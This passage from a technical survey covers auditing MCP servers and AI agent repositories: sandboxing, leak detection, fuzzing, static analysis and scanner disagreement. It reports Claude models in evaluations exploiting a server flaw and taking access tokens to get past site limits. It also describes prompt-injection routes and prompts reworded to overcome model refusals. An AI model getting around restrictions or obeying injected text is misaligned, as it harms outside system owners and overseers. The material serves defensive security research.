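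Agents often settle for such weaker checks. Of 181 failed runs in DeployBench, 102 ended because the agent decided it had finished. An audit that accepts the setup agent's claim that setup succeeded will therefore overstate its execution coverage. A separate program should check the result. In SetupX, for example, one agent looks for faults in the finished environment and another runs commands to verify each fault.

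A program may run without reaching the behaviour that the auditor wants to examine. Each of MEnvAgent's tasks involves a known bug and the maintainers' fix. Tests that detect the bug should fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. The selected tests passed on the fixed code in 49.0% of tasks, but they also failed on the buggy code in only 38.4% of all tasks. So in about a fifth of the environments that appeared to work, the tests could not reveal the bug.

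The same thing can happen in a test for path traversal. A file server may install, start and list its tools, but reject every request because nobody has configured a workspace folder. An auditor who requests a file that should be off limits gets an error and may conclude that the server blocked the attack. Requesting a permitted file first avoids this mistake. If the server doesn't return that file's contents, the test hasn't reached the code that opens files, so the error can't show whether the server is vulnerable to path traversal.

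### Isolation as a cause of lost coverage

Auditors deliberately cause some failures by restricting what the program can reach, because a program with unrestricted access can harm third parties. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

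Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* in October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one Claude model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands and finish the calculation. Another Claude model took working access tokens from a settings file on a local government's map site and queried the server directly. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping.

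Persistence also makes a setup agent useful, since its task is to keep trying until the program runs. None of the reported cases involved a repository audit, but an agent that lacks a credential could look for one in the same way. Auditors should keep real secrets out of the agent's reach and treat a missing credential as a reason to stop.

Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. It also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline, as The Tribune reported in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic lost some test coverage as a result. An auditor of agent repositories who also cut internet access would lose more, because Dai and colleagues found that 156 of their 157 projects could send data or trigger actions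 over a network. File tools may still work offline, but a tool that searches the web or posts a comment can only return an error.

An auditor can reduce these losses by allowing downloads while building the container and cutting the network before running the program. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, packs the test dependencies into the container image so that the network can be restricted, and enforces the restrictions from a separate process that the agent cannot change. Anything left over from the build also needs to be removed. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes test environments that agents build for other agents, with separate accounts for building and using them and a clean-up in between. In an audit, the same precaution would keep credentials used during the build away from the program under test.

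When SandScope blocks a server's outbound connection, suitable monitoring still records the host and port the server tried to reach, which may reveal an undisclosed destination even though no data left the machine. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* instead logs outbound requests to external services. Logging without blocking keeps more tools working but leaves third parties exposed, so it suits a known test account better than a stranger's code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found that models had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these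 cases compromised an outside system.

### What better setup agents could recover

Better setup agents should continue to reduce failures from dependencies, undocumented commands, hard-coded paths and protocol versions, because the information needed to fix them is usually in the repository, in the error messages or on the public web. But repairing builds alone would have a limited effect. Of the 72 repositories in the SandScope study that did build, 35 completed the scan. At that rate, fixing all 19 build failures would have added fewer than ten completed scans. Most of the other repaired repositories would have stopped at startup, where missing settings and credentials also cause failures.

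An auditor can solve some of the remaining problems with money, by renting a graphics processor, paying for a model, or opening an account with a service that accepts new customers. ExecutionAgent needed 74 minutes per project, so setting up thousands of repositories at that rate takes a lot of machine time, though many can run at once.

A setup agent cannot obtain legitimate access to a company's private database or revive a service that has shut down. It also cannot start a library that contains no program unless someone first writes an application around it, and the audit then covers that application too. Network restrictions will remain as long as auditors cannot trust the code or the agent driving it. Even among servers that were already running, about a third of those in *Exposed by Design* did not get a full test.

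As setup agents fix the easier failures, a growing share of the repositories that still don't run will need private accounts and outside services. These repositories are likely to include many of the tools that handle email, customer records or cloud systems, where a flaw could do the most damage. The group left untested could therefore become more dangerous as it shrinks.

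## What a completed run proves and what it leaves untested

When a repository runs, an auditor can collect runtime evidence, a record of what the program did under test. If a tool returns a secret the auditor planted, this proves that the tool can leak it, but a test that finds no leak shows only that none appeared in the calls it made.

### How SandScope looks for leaks

SandScope's search for planted values has five steps:

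1. *Plant markers.* SandScope puts unique values in environment variables (settings that a program inherits at startup, often including API keys), in files in a prepared directory, and in the inputs it will send to tools. Each place gets its own marker, so a leaked secret looks different from a repeated input.
2. *Start the server.* SandScope completes the handshake, requests the tool list and keeps a full record of the messages.
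3. *Choose tools.* It prefers tools whose names and descriptions suggest reading settings, listing files or reporting status. It skips any that seem to delete, write, install or execute something.
4. *Build arguments.* It fills in each tool's inputs from the schema. A text field gets the input marker, a path field gets the location of a marked file, a number field gets a small constant, and a field with fixed options gets the first one.
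5. *Search the replies.* It looks for each marker, whole or in part, in any text that a model would see. It repeats the search after removing separators and after decoding base64, hexadecimal and ROT13, three simple ways of rewriting text.

A match is a witness, a recorded case in which marked test data travelled from a source to a sink. The record includes the matched text, where it came from, where it appeared and how it was found, so another person can check the match.

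Tan and colleagues first tried SandScope on 30 test programs in Go, Python, Rust and TypeScript for which they already knew the right answers. SandScope flagged 16 of the 18 programs that should have produced a finding, a recall of 0.889. It flagged none of the 12 harmless programs, so its precision, the share of reported findings that were correct, was 1.000. The two programs it missed imitated malware contacting its controller but left no trace of the contact in their output, and SandScope cannot detect hidden network traffic without a separate monitor.

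Twelve harmless programs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless program in five would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 12. In a separate test of disguised markers, a plain text search found the marker in three of seven forms, and SandScope found it in all seven. That test is also limited, because SandScope's decoding steps were designed to reverse the four extra forms.

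SandScope's deeper pass searched for witnesses in the 33 real-world repositories that ran again after the shallow scan, and recorded 60 in 12 of them. Of these witnesses, 55 came from nine of the 26 dedicated MCP servers and five came from three of the seven looser projects.

### Why a witness is not yet a vulnerability

In one repository, SandScope sent its input marker to a tool that looks up code repositories. The marker didn't identify a repository that the tool could open, so the tool returned an error message that repeated the marker. This counted as a witness because marked text had travelled from the tool's input to a reply that a model would see. But the tool disclosed nothing new, because the caller had supplied that text.

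In another repository, a tool for inspecting environment variables returned a marker that SandScope had planted in the environment. This is more worrying, because on a developer's machine the same tool could return a real API key, but returning such values may be the tool's purpose. To call it a vulnerability, an auditor would need to know which variables the developer meant to expose and whether a stranger's text could make an agent call the tool. The 60 witnesses include both leaked values and echoed inputs, and Tan and colleagues do not present them as verified vulnerabilities.

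Recording more of a program's behaviour doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a tool that runs a server in a container, sends it hostile inputs and monitors its file access, network connections and commands through the operating system. The tool flagged all nine of the deliberately vulnerable servers it was tested on, but it gave five of them the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from malicious tools to outdated packages. The monitor probably picked up activity that the five servers shared rather than the flaw in each. The test also included no sound servers, so it cannot show whether the tool can distinguish flawed servers from sound ones.

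### MCP-FSD's three-case test

MCP-FSD, the framework for finding servers that read files outside their proper scope, also tests whether the access was legitimate. For each suspect tool, it first infers a boundary, the set of files the tool needs for its stated job. A language model drafts the boundary from the server's launch settings and the tool's description and inputs. MCP-FSD then widens it to cover files the program needs to run. A Git tool's boundary, for example, lets it read and write files in the selected repository but only read the software libraries.

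MCP-FSD then places a file of fake credentials outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it. A language model tries different arguments until the tool returns the credentials or the attempts run out. If an attempt works, MCP-FSD runs three cases, using a sandbox that enforces the boundary in two of them:

| Case | Result needed to pass | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful call without the sandbox | The reply contains the fake credentials | A false alarm from reading the code, such as a check elsewhere that stops the attack |
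| Benign call inside the sandbox | The tool works normally and the sandbox blocks nothing | A sandbox so strict that it breaks the tool, which would make any attack appear to fail |
| Harmful call inside the sandbox | The credentials do not come back | A leak that needs only files inside the boundary |

The harmful call without the sandbox demonstrates the leak. It runs with the program's normal access to the machine, so Huang and colleagues used controlled installations with fake secrets. The other two cases show that enforcing the boundary would stop the leak without disrupting the tool's ordinary work.

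If the harmful call fails inside the sandbox with an explicit permission error, the run counts as a pass and the cause is clear. An empty reply also counts as a pass, but it doesn't show which operation the sandbox blocked, and the call may have failed for another reason.

A bigger weakness is that all three cases depend on the inferred boundary, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate their boundaries were. Suppose a developer builds a tool to read any file on the user's machine, and MCP-FSD wrongly limits it to one folder. The tool will return the fake credentials when run without the sandbox, and will open the harmless file but fail to reach the credentials when run inside it. It will pass all three cases while doing what its developer intended, so a person still has to judge whether the boundary is right.

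MCP-FSD confirmed 150 instances in this way. In 136 of them, the exact fake credentials appeared in the reply to the unsandboxed call but not in the reply to the sandboxed one. It confirmed the other 14 from different evidence, such as a file the tool had written or a change in the form of its reply.

The 150 instances do not show what share of servers are vulnerable. Dividing them by the 4,806 triaged servers gives 3.1%, and dividing by all 21,097 listings gives 0.7%, but each instance is a combination of a tool and a boundary, so one server can contribute several. Most of the servers in either denominator never went through the three cases, and dividing by them treats every untested server as safe. The rate among tested tools would overstate prevalence, because MCP-FSD tested tools that its static screening had already picked as likely to return file contents. A prevalence rate would need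 a random sample of servers, the same test for each, and a count of vulnerable servers instead of instances.

### The flaw in `git_add`

One of the confirmed flaws was in the Git server from the Model Context Protocol's own collection of reference servers. It is listed as CVE-2026-27735 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The server's `git_add` tool stages files, meaning it adds their contents to the set of changes for the next commit. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026), the tool didn't check that the files were inside the repository. It passed their paths to GitPython, a Python library, through a function that also accepted relative paths leading outside the repository. Git then stored a copy of whatever file the path led to.

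The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.1.14. According to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026), the tool now passes the paths to Git's command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository. The same notice rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.4 out of 10.

A staged file's contents reach the model only when the agent calls a second tool, `git_diff_staged`, which displays the staged changes. Huang and colleagues therefore tested the staging and diff calls in sequence on the unpatched version. Without the sandbox, the sequence returned the fake credentials. Inside the sandbox, the same two tools worked on an ordinary file in the repository, but the harmful sequence ended in a permission error and returned no credentials.

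In this case, the boundary the model inferred has unusually firm support from outside the model. The user had selected a repository, Git itself refuses files outside it, and the maintainers accepted the report and changed the code.

The flaw also shows that a competent audit can leave other flaws behind. The security company Cyata had audited the same server earlier. In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, Cyata reported three other flaws and told anyone on a version before 2025.12.18 to update. Those findings were sound, but they didn't show that the rest of the server was safe. OSV lists 2025.12.18 among the versions with the `git_add` flaw, so a user who updated to that version still had a tool that could copy files from outside the repository.

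### What a clean run leaves open

The difference between a positive result and a clean one follows from the definition of the flaw. For a tool *t* in a particular installation, Huang and colleagues write Reach(*t*) for every file operation that an attacker could cause by influencing the tool's arguments. They write *B*(*t*) for the operations that the tool's purpose and setup justify. The tool has the flaw when

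Reach(*t*) ⊄ *B*(*t*),

meaning that at least one operation in Reach(*t*) lies outside *B*(*t*). A single call can prove this. To prove the opposite, an auditor would have to account for every argument an attacker could supply.

A positive run shows how one version, in one setup, responded to one input. A clean run shows only that the tested calls produced no effects the test could detect. Other calls could still be harmful, and a test may omit the harmful ones for several common reasons.

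A completed run may leave a tool untested because the auditor deliberately avoided it. SandScope skips tools that appear to write, delete or execute, which protects the test machine and any outside accounts but leaves out many of the tools that could do the most damage. An auditor with a disposable container and fake data could risk calling more of them.

Even when the auditor makes the harmful call, its effect may not appear in the reply. Huang and colleagues found that a tool in the `mcp-architect` server used a project name from the caller to build the path for saving a file, without checking the resulting path. In their test, the tool wrote a file outside its storage directory. Their usual check, which looks for credentials in the reply, could not have detected this, so they looked for the file itself.

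Attackers can also use some servers to send requests to internal network addresses that they cannot reach directly. In one confirmed case in *Exposed by Design*, the main sign was that the server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3.

Other tools need inputs that a simple test won't produce. Of MCP-FSD's 150 instances, 144 needed only a plain file path, but six required a valid document, such as a Word file or a 3D model, with the path inside it. Those tools would have rejected a bare path before opening anything. A login requirement or an empty account can also stop a test whose arguments satisfy the schema.

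A tool may also change the data before returning it. SandScope can recognise a marker encoded in base64, but not one that the tool has encrypted, compressed or hashed. It can also miss a leak from a tool that isn't malicious. For example, a tool's summary of a confidential document may reveal everything important in it without repeating any of the marked text.

A malicious server can also present harmless tool descriptions at first and replace them later. *Exposed by Design* checked for this by requesting the tool list twice, with either a 30-second wait or a tool call in between, so it would miss a server that waited until the next day to replace them.

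A search for leaks also misses other kinds of flaws. AgentDoS, a tool described in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looks for flaws that can make an agent use excessive computing resources. It found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents, and none of these flaws requires a secret to appear in a reply.

### Running the whole agent

SandScope and MCP-FSD call an MCP server's tools directly, with no language model choosing between them. That makes the tests cheap and fairly repeatable, but it leaves out the part of an agent that an attacker's text would influence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, tested complete agents with a system called AgentFuzz. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, did the same with a focus on attacks that need several tools. Both had to supply much more than a server test does:

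| | SandScope | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program under test | MCP server | Whole agent with a web service | Whole agent with several tools |
| What chooses the tools | The test program | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
| What the auditor supplies | A working start command and marked data | Recording code added by hand, the web address that accepts requests, and a paid model | The tools' source code, recording code, and a paid model |
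| Number tested | 33 servers and related projects in the deeper pass | 20 agents | 20 agents |
| Typical cost | 3.2 seconds (median, shallow scan) | 3.45 processor hours and at most $6.90 in model fees per agent | 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens per agent |

AgentFuzz searches an agent's source code for sinks, such as the places where the agent executes code or queries a database, and traces which functions lead to each one. A language model writes an ordinary request that should cause the agent to use those functions. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions ran, and revises the wording if the agent used different ones. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz adds harmless test code to it and checks whether the code reaches the sink too.

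The 20 agents contained 828 sinks, and AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each. It reported 34 flaws in 14 agents, and Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all of them. For 14 of the 34, they needed extra wording to overcome the model's refusals or instructions. An auditor who had tried a plainly malicious request and stopped when the model refused might have recorded a clean result, even though the code behind the model was defective.

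Liu and colleagues also checked some of AgentFuzz's clean results, which few studies do. They read the code for a random sample of 83 sinks where it had found nothing. Users could not influence the data reaching 78 of them, and strict checks protected another four. The last was a real flaw. The agent stored the attacker's text during one exchange and executed it only in a later exchange of the same conversation, but AgentFuzz tested one request at a time.

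There was one miss among the 83 sinks sampled from the 794 that had no finding. If the sample is typical, about 10 of the 794 are vulnerable, though with so few cases the true number could be anywhere from one to about 50. Liu and colleagues report 97% recall, based on only 35 known flaws. Ten missed flaws would lower it to about 77%.

ChainFuzzer looks for harm that builds up over several tool calls within one task. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug may search the web for a patch, download it, save it as a file and run it. Each tool works as intended, but the agent has run a stranger's code on the user's machine. ChainFuzzer starts with tools that can do damage, finds others that could feed data into them, and writes requests that should make the agent call the tools in the order the data would flow. It reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of them needed more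 than one tool, so a test that called each tool separately would have missed them.

ChainFuzzer's standard of confirmation is looser than MCP-FSD's. For command injection, it requires only that text an attacker can influence reaches a function that executes commands. Some agents are built to execute commands, and the test doesn't separate intended use from misuse. In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful text also came from the agent's own user. That is a serious problem when the agent runs on a company's server, but much less so when users run it on their own machines.

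Whole agents also behave differently from one run to the next. In a sample of 200 tool sequences, ChainFuzzer's initial requests led the agent through the full intended sequence in 27% of runs. After ChainFuzzer revised the requests using records of the failed runs, the figure rose to 95%.

If an agent completes a sequence 27% of the time and an auditor tries it five times, the chance that all five attempts fail is (1 − 0.27)⁵, or about 21%, assuming the attempts are independent. For a mixed set of requests that succeed 27% of the time on average, the average chance of five failures is higher, because some requests nearly always work and others almost never do. ChainFuzzer's results show such a mix, since 9.5% of initial requests succeeded five times in a row. Only about 0.1% would have done so if every request had the same 27% chance.

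These rates belong to GPT-5.1, and an agent that uses another model may have quite different ones.

The same variability also affects auditing tools that use a model. *ToFu* includes a comparison with VIPER, a tool that searches source code for suspicious paths and then has an agent try to exploit them. VIPER flagged 48 servers, and its agent confirmed an exploit in 11 of them. The agent's choices varied between runs even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable, so another run might have confirmed a different set. The other 37 servers may still be exploitable.

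An auditor who reports a clean result for a whole agent should record how many runs took place and how many reached the suspect code. If all 20 of 20 runs reached it and the agent rejected the harmful input each time, the auditor has some reason to trust the agent's defences against that input. If the agent never called the tool containing that code, the 20 runs tested only the wording of the request.

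## What source code shows without running it

If a program won't start, or a test never reaches the suspect code, an auditor can still read the source. Reading it produces static evidence, which can cover branches that a test could reach only with a login, a paid account or an unusual input file.

Reading the code can also expose a weak check that an ordinary attack would miss. Huang and colleagues, who developed MCP-FSD, report that MCP's reference Filesystem server once had a path check that only compared the beginning of a path with the permitted folder. If that folder was `/home/ann/work`, the check would refuse `/home/ann/secrets.txt` but accept `/home/ann/work-private/plan.txt`, because it starts with the same characters. A tester who tried only unrelated folders would see every attempt fail, but someone reading the code could spot the flaw without sending a request.

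### Following data from source to sink

Many source-code scanners look for a route by which untrusted data could reach a sensitive operation. Agent Audit, an open-source scanner for Python agents, works roughly as follows, as Zhang, Nian and Zhao explain in *AGENT AUDIT* (2026):

1. *Parse the file.* The scanner converts the text into a syntax tree, which identifies each function, assignment and call.
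2. *Mark the sources.* It treats function parameters, data from web requests and text returned by a model as untrusted.
3. *Follow the values.* If the code copies an untrusted value or builds a longer string from it, the new value is untrusted too.
4. *Look for safeguards.* The scanner checks whether the code cleans or tests the value along the way.
5. *Check the sinks.* It looks for untrusted values that reach an operation that executes code, runs a command or queries a database.

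Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score and suppresses findings that score below 0.30. The score starts at 0.90 for a finding in a function that the model can call as a tool, and at 0.55 for one in an ordinary function. If Agent Audit recognises a safeguard, it multiplies the score by 0.20, so a tool finding drops to 0.18 before any other adjustment. One recognised safeguard is Python's `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type. Confirming that a command is text doesn't make the command harmless, so this rule could hide a real command injection.

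Judging whether a safeguard works is harder than finding one. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, that checked only the first word of a command and then passed the whole line to the shell. An attacker could put a forbidden command after a permitted first word. A scanner can detect both the check and the shell call, but recognizing the flaw also requires a model of how a shell interprets the rest of the line.

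### Why agents strain this method

In an ordinary web application, untrusted data arrives in web requests, and scanners can recognize the code that reads them. In an agent, an attacker's text may enter the model in a document and come out as a tool argument, so the scanner must treat the model's output as untrusted too.

AutoGPT 0.4.2 had a flaw of this kind. Its tool for copying a code repository took a web address from the model, inserted the user's GitHub name and access key, and connected. The address check accepted any host that used HTTPS, so an attacker who got the model to copy a repository from the attacker's own server would receive the key. A scanner that treats the model's output as safe would miss this flaw.

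Agent frameworks also hide the connections between parts of a program. A developer often turns a function into a tool by adding a decorator, a short label such as `@function_tool`, on the line above it. The framework then makes the function available to the model, although no line in the developer's code calls it. A scanner that follows only visible calls may report the function as unused.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that has two agents. A research agent can search the web and hand its work to an operations agent, which can send email. The program declares the handover as a setting of the research agent, the email tool as an entry in a list, and the need for human approval as an option on that tool. The two agents also share a memory. A scanner has to interpret all these settings to detect that text from a web page could influence an email.

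An agent's source code limits which steps can come next, but the model's output determines whether the agent searches, hands over the task, or answers at once. Static analysis therefore has to include every step the code permits, and some of the routes it reports may never occur in practice.

### Three ways to represent an agent

Agent Audit examines each function separately and checks MCP configuration files for excessive permissions and exposed keys. Wang and colleagues' AgentFlow builds one graph of a program's agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. It reports a risk when a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and data from the agent can enter that tool's arguments.

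Cui's tool AgentSecGraph, described in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), builds a small graph around each sensitive operation, showing where its data may come from and what safeguards surround it. Cui gives the example of three tools with the same command-execution line. The first passes the agent's input to the command, the second replaces that input with a fixed value beforehand, and the third passes it on only after checking it against a list of permitted values. A search for the line alone would treat all three alike.

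| Tool | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | 40 flaws found, with 6 false alarms |
| AgentFlow | 5,399 Python projects | 4,357 findings in 238 projects |
| AgentSecGraph | 67 repositories | 23,866 sensitive operations, 9,821 of them with a traced source |

Agent Audit's result probably overstates how well it would do on other code, because its developers also built the test set. About half of the 42 flaws were exposed credentials or problems in MCP configuration, and Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found only one of these. Agent Audit also does not follow data from one function to another. If a tool passes a command to a helper function that runs it, Agent Audit does not trace the command into the helper.

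Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), a rival group, reported a less favourable comparison later in *AGENTLENS*. They ran Agent Audit on Langflow, a program for building agents, and manual review confirmed none of Agent Audit's findings, some of which were dummy keys in test files. On the coding agent Aider, three findings were valid.

Wang and colleagues manually checked 100 risks that AgentFlow reported and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the data route was real, but AgentFlow treated the operation as more dangerous than it was. In 13 of those 25 cases, the operation only read files. An auditor looking for leaks would want to see these cases, and counting them as correct would raise the precision from 73% to 86%.

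Wang and colleagues also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had reported no risks, and found nine risks it had missed. Common causes were tools attached at runtime and custom code for running commands. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds per project, so auditors can use it on far more repositories than they could run.

AgentSecGraph traced a source for 84% of file writes and 65% of file reads, but only 11% of external tool calls and 2% of browser actions. It therefore provides the least evidence about some of the operations most typical of agents. When it finds no source, one may still exist outside the local code it follows.

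Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards or limits on use kept the other 20 from being vulnerabilities. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often such behaviours are vulnerabilities. But they show that untrusted data can reach a powerful operation in a program that works safely.

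### Better rules and chains of weaknesses

General scanners miss many agent flaws because nobody has written rules to detect them. ClawAudit adds such rules for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to files, a browser and messaging apps. It examines the parts of OpenClaw's own code that build prompts, load skills, call tools and check permissions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases the rules on 229 published OpenClaw advisories and tests them on 217 later ones.

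Semgrep's detection rate on the later advisories rose from 21.7% to 66.8% with the new rules. The rate for CodeQL, a scanner that can follow some data between functions, rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. Testing on later advisories guards against rules that only match old flaws. But all the advisories came from one project, so the rules may partly reflect how OpenClaw's developers write code. The rules also raised so many alerts on current code that people had to do substantial sorting.

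AgentLens (Lv et al.) looks for weaknesses that become dangerous in combination. In Aider, for example, one model plans code changes and another makes them. The function call between them switches off a protective step, so malicious instructions that influence the planning model can reach the editing model unchecked. AgentLens records such weak points and the agent's safeguards in a graph, searches for routes from outside input to a dangerous operation, and then tests those routes on the running agent.

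Across five coding agents, AgentLens flagged 535 components as potentially weak, narrowed them to 70 routes, and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by execution. The number of flagged components was a poor predictor of the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Goose had 303 flagged components and 12 confirmed vulnerabilities, while Roo-Code had 31 and 10. Without running the agents, the audit would have produced only 70 unconfirmed routes.

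### How many known flaws reading recovers

AgentXploit, the system by Liang and colleagues, most directly measures what is lost when the code isn't run. One AI agent reads the repository and writes down possible attack routes, and another tries them on a running copy. The benchmark contains 72 known flaws in 12 agent projects and frameworks. In 59 of them, the attack enters through an interface that the attacker can use directly, and in the other 13 it enters through material that the agent later reads, such as a retrieved document.

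| Test | What the system received | All 72 | 59 direct | 13 indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | The repository, with no execution | 71.8% | 74.6% | 59.0% |
| Exploit only | A description of the flaw and a running copy | 88.0% | 91.5% | 71.8% |
| End to end | The repository and a running copy | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

To get credit for analysis alone, the system had to identify the known dangerous operation and a suitable place where the attacker's data could enter. Over three runs, it did so for an average of about 52 of the 72 flaws, and in the end-to-end test it found and exploited an average of about 43. Reading the code therefore recovered most of the known routes from entry point to dangerous operation, but an auditor without a running copy could not have told which ones worked.

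Finding the route was often the harder part. In the first end-to-end run, 20 of the 29 failures occurred because the analysis missed the known route, including all five failures on indirect attacks. The benchmark has only 13 indirect flaws, so one more success or failure changes the success rate on them by almost eight percentage points.

The recovery rate also does not count false alarms, which Liang and colleagues checked in only one repository, the coding agent OpenHands. Of the five candidates, two were valid and within the scope of the test, one was a security problem outside that scope, and two were false alarms. Five candidates are too few to estimate precision in other repositories.

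The benchmark kept only flaws in projects that the researchers could run, which is a more serious limitation for an auditor of unrunnable repositories. Nobody has measured whether the 71.8% figure would hold for projects that won't start. Their source may lack a component or settings file needed to complete the route, which would make the analysis harder, but some may be small, unfinished projects that are easier to read.

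The model may have seen some of these published flaws during training. Liang and colleagues tested this on 20 of them by renaming functions and variables, removing comments and moving files. Average recovery fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, so the system did not depend heavily on familiar names. The model could still have remembered the underlying code patterns. The tests used GPT-5.1-Codex, and newer models may recover more.

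### When the parser cannot read the language

Static analysis can fail on code that runs. The auditing tool built by a separate team, also cited as Huang and colleagues, flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers when it ran them. In static mode, it flagged only the two written in Python, because it could not parse the JavaScript in the other seven.

The published results give each of the seven JavaScript servers a static score of 0.0 out of 100, with a dash in place of a risk level. The two Python servers have static scores of 15.0 and 29.0. One of the JavaScript servers would execute code supplied by an attacker, and it had the highest dynamic score of all nine, 65.3. A registry that sorted servers by static score would rank all seven JavaScript servers as the safest, even though the static analysis had not read their code.

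A clean result should mean that the scanner examined the code and its rules found nothing. If the parser fails, the scanner hasn't examined the code, so the auditor should leave the score blank and record the reason. The auditor should do the same for individual files when only part of a repository parses. A repository with unparsed code remains undetermined unless other evidence is conclusive.

Many agent projects are written in JavaScript or TypeScript, which several analysis tools support less well than Python. Among SandScope's targets, Node projects outnumbered Python ones by more than two to one. AgentFlow supports only Python. Agent Audit applies simple text patterns to JavaScript and TypeScript, and AgentSecGraph traces data less thoroughly in those languages than in Python. Tools can also fail on a language they support. When Wang and colleagues compared three tools on 60 Python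 projects, AgentFlow timed out on one project and Agentic Radar failed on 29.

A scanner may also run to completion and still miss harmful behaviour. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test with 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. The scanner mcp-scan flagged only four of the servers, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. A clean result from the 2025 version was therefore almost no evidence that a server was free of the other types of attack, though later versions may do better.

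### Thousands of candidates

Even when the parser works, an auditor may get more candidates than people can check. MCP-FSD's static analysis returned results for 4,292 servers and flagged 2,818 of them (66%), with 10,304 candidates in total. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) used other scanners on 222 Python MCP repositories and found at least one weakness in 191 (86%). Flagging most servers gives a registry little help in deciding which ones to examine.

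Checking all of MCP-FSD's candidates by hand would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. Sorting them by label wouldn't shorten the work much, because 62% had the highest severity level. A quarter of the flagged repositories produced just over half of the candidates.

These candidates are not directly comparable with the 150 instances that MCP-FSD confirmed by execution. A candidate is a place in the code that may need fixing, so if ten tools use the same faulty function, the scanner may report one candidate, while testing could confirm several instances.

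MCP-FSD used four filters to choose what to test. It favoured flaws that return file contents, findings linked to an MCP tool, and inputs that looked like file paths, and it required that the server run locally over stdio. A dynamic test needs a server that runs, but whether it runs has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. An auditor who uses such filters should keep a separate list of the candidates excluded only because the server would not run.

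MCP-FSD used a language model for much of its static analysis, including finding the tools in the code and classifying whether they checked file paths. On 297 hand-labelled findings, its classifier for faulty path checks had a precision of 95.3%. This figure measures how often the code it flagged matched the pattern, not whether an attack would succeed. Huang and colleagues leave to future work a full accuracy study of the model-dependent steps and full reporting of the model versions and prompts. Another team might therefore not get the same candidates from the same code.

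### How far scanners disagree

Running several scanners doesn't necessarily shorten the list of findings. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skill packages from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills. VirusTotal checks files against dozens of antivirus engines. A pattern scanner looks for risky code and text, such as exposed keys. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests.

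At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Of those, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. Any two scanners overlapped on at most 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged.

Part of this disagreement comes from how often each scanner raises a flag. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, compared with 8% for VirusTotal and 7% for the pattern scanner. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the pattern scanner did, their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5%. The published counts make it possible to calculate the same limit for each pair:

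| Pair | Flagged by both | Actual overlap | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| VirusTotal and pattern scanner | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern scanner flagged, so the two agreed more than the raw figure suggests. The main disagreement was between VirusTotal and the pattern scanner, which rarely flagged the same skills even though both examine the packaged files and flagged similar numbers.

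The scanners checked for different things. ClawHub's own review classed 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them, while SkillSpector had flagged only 14. Among the 25,504 skills that the review classed as suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75%. A language model assigned these classes after seeing the scanners' results, so they are not an independent measure of the scanners' accuracy. Still, a registry that acted only when all three scanners agreed would have missed at least 192 of the 206 malicious skills identified by the review.

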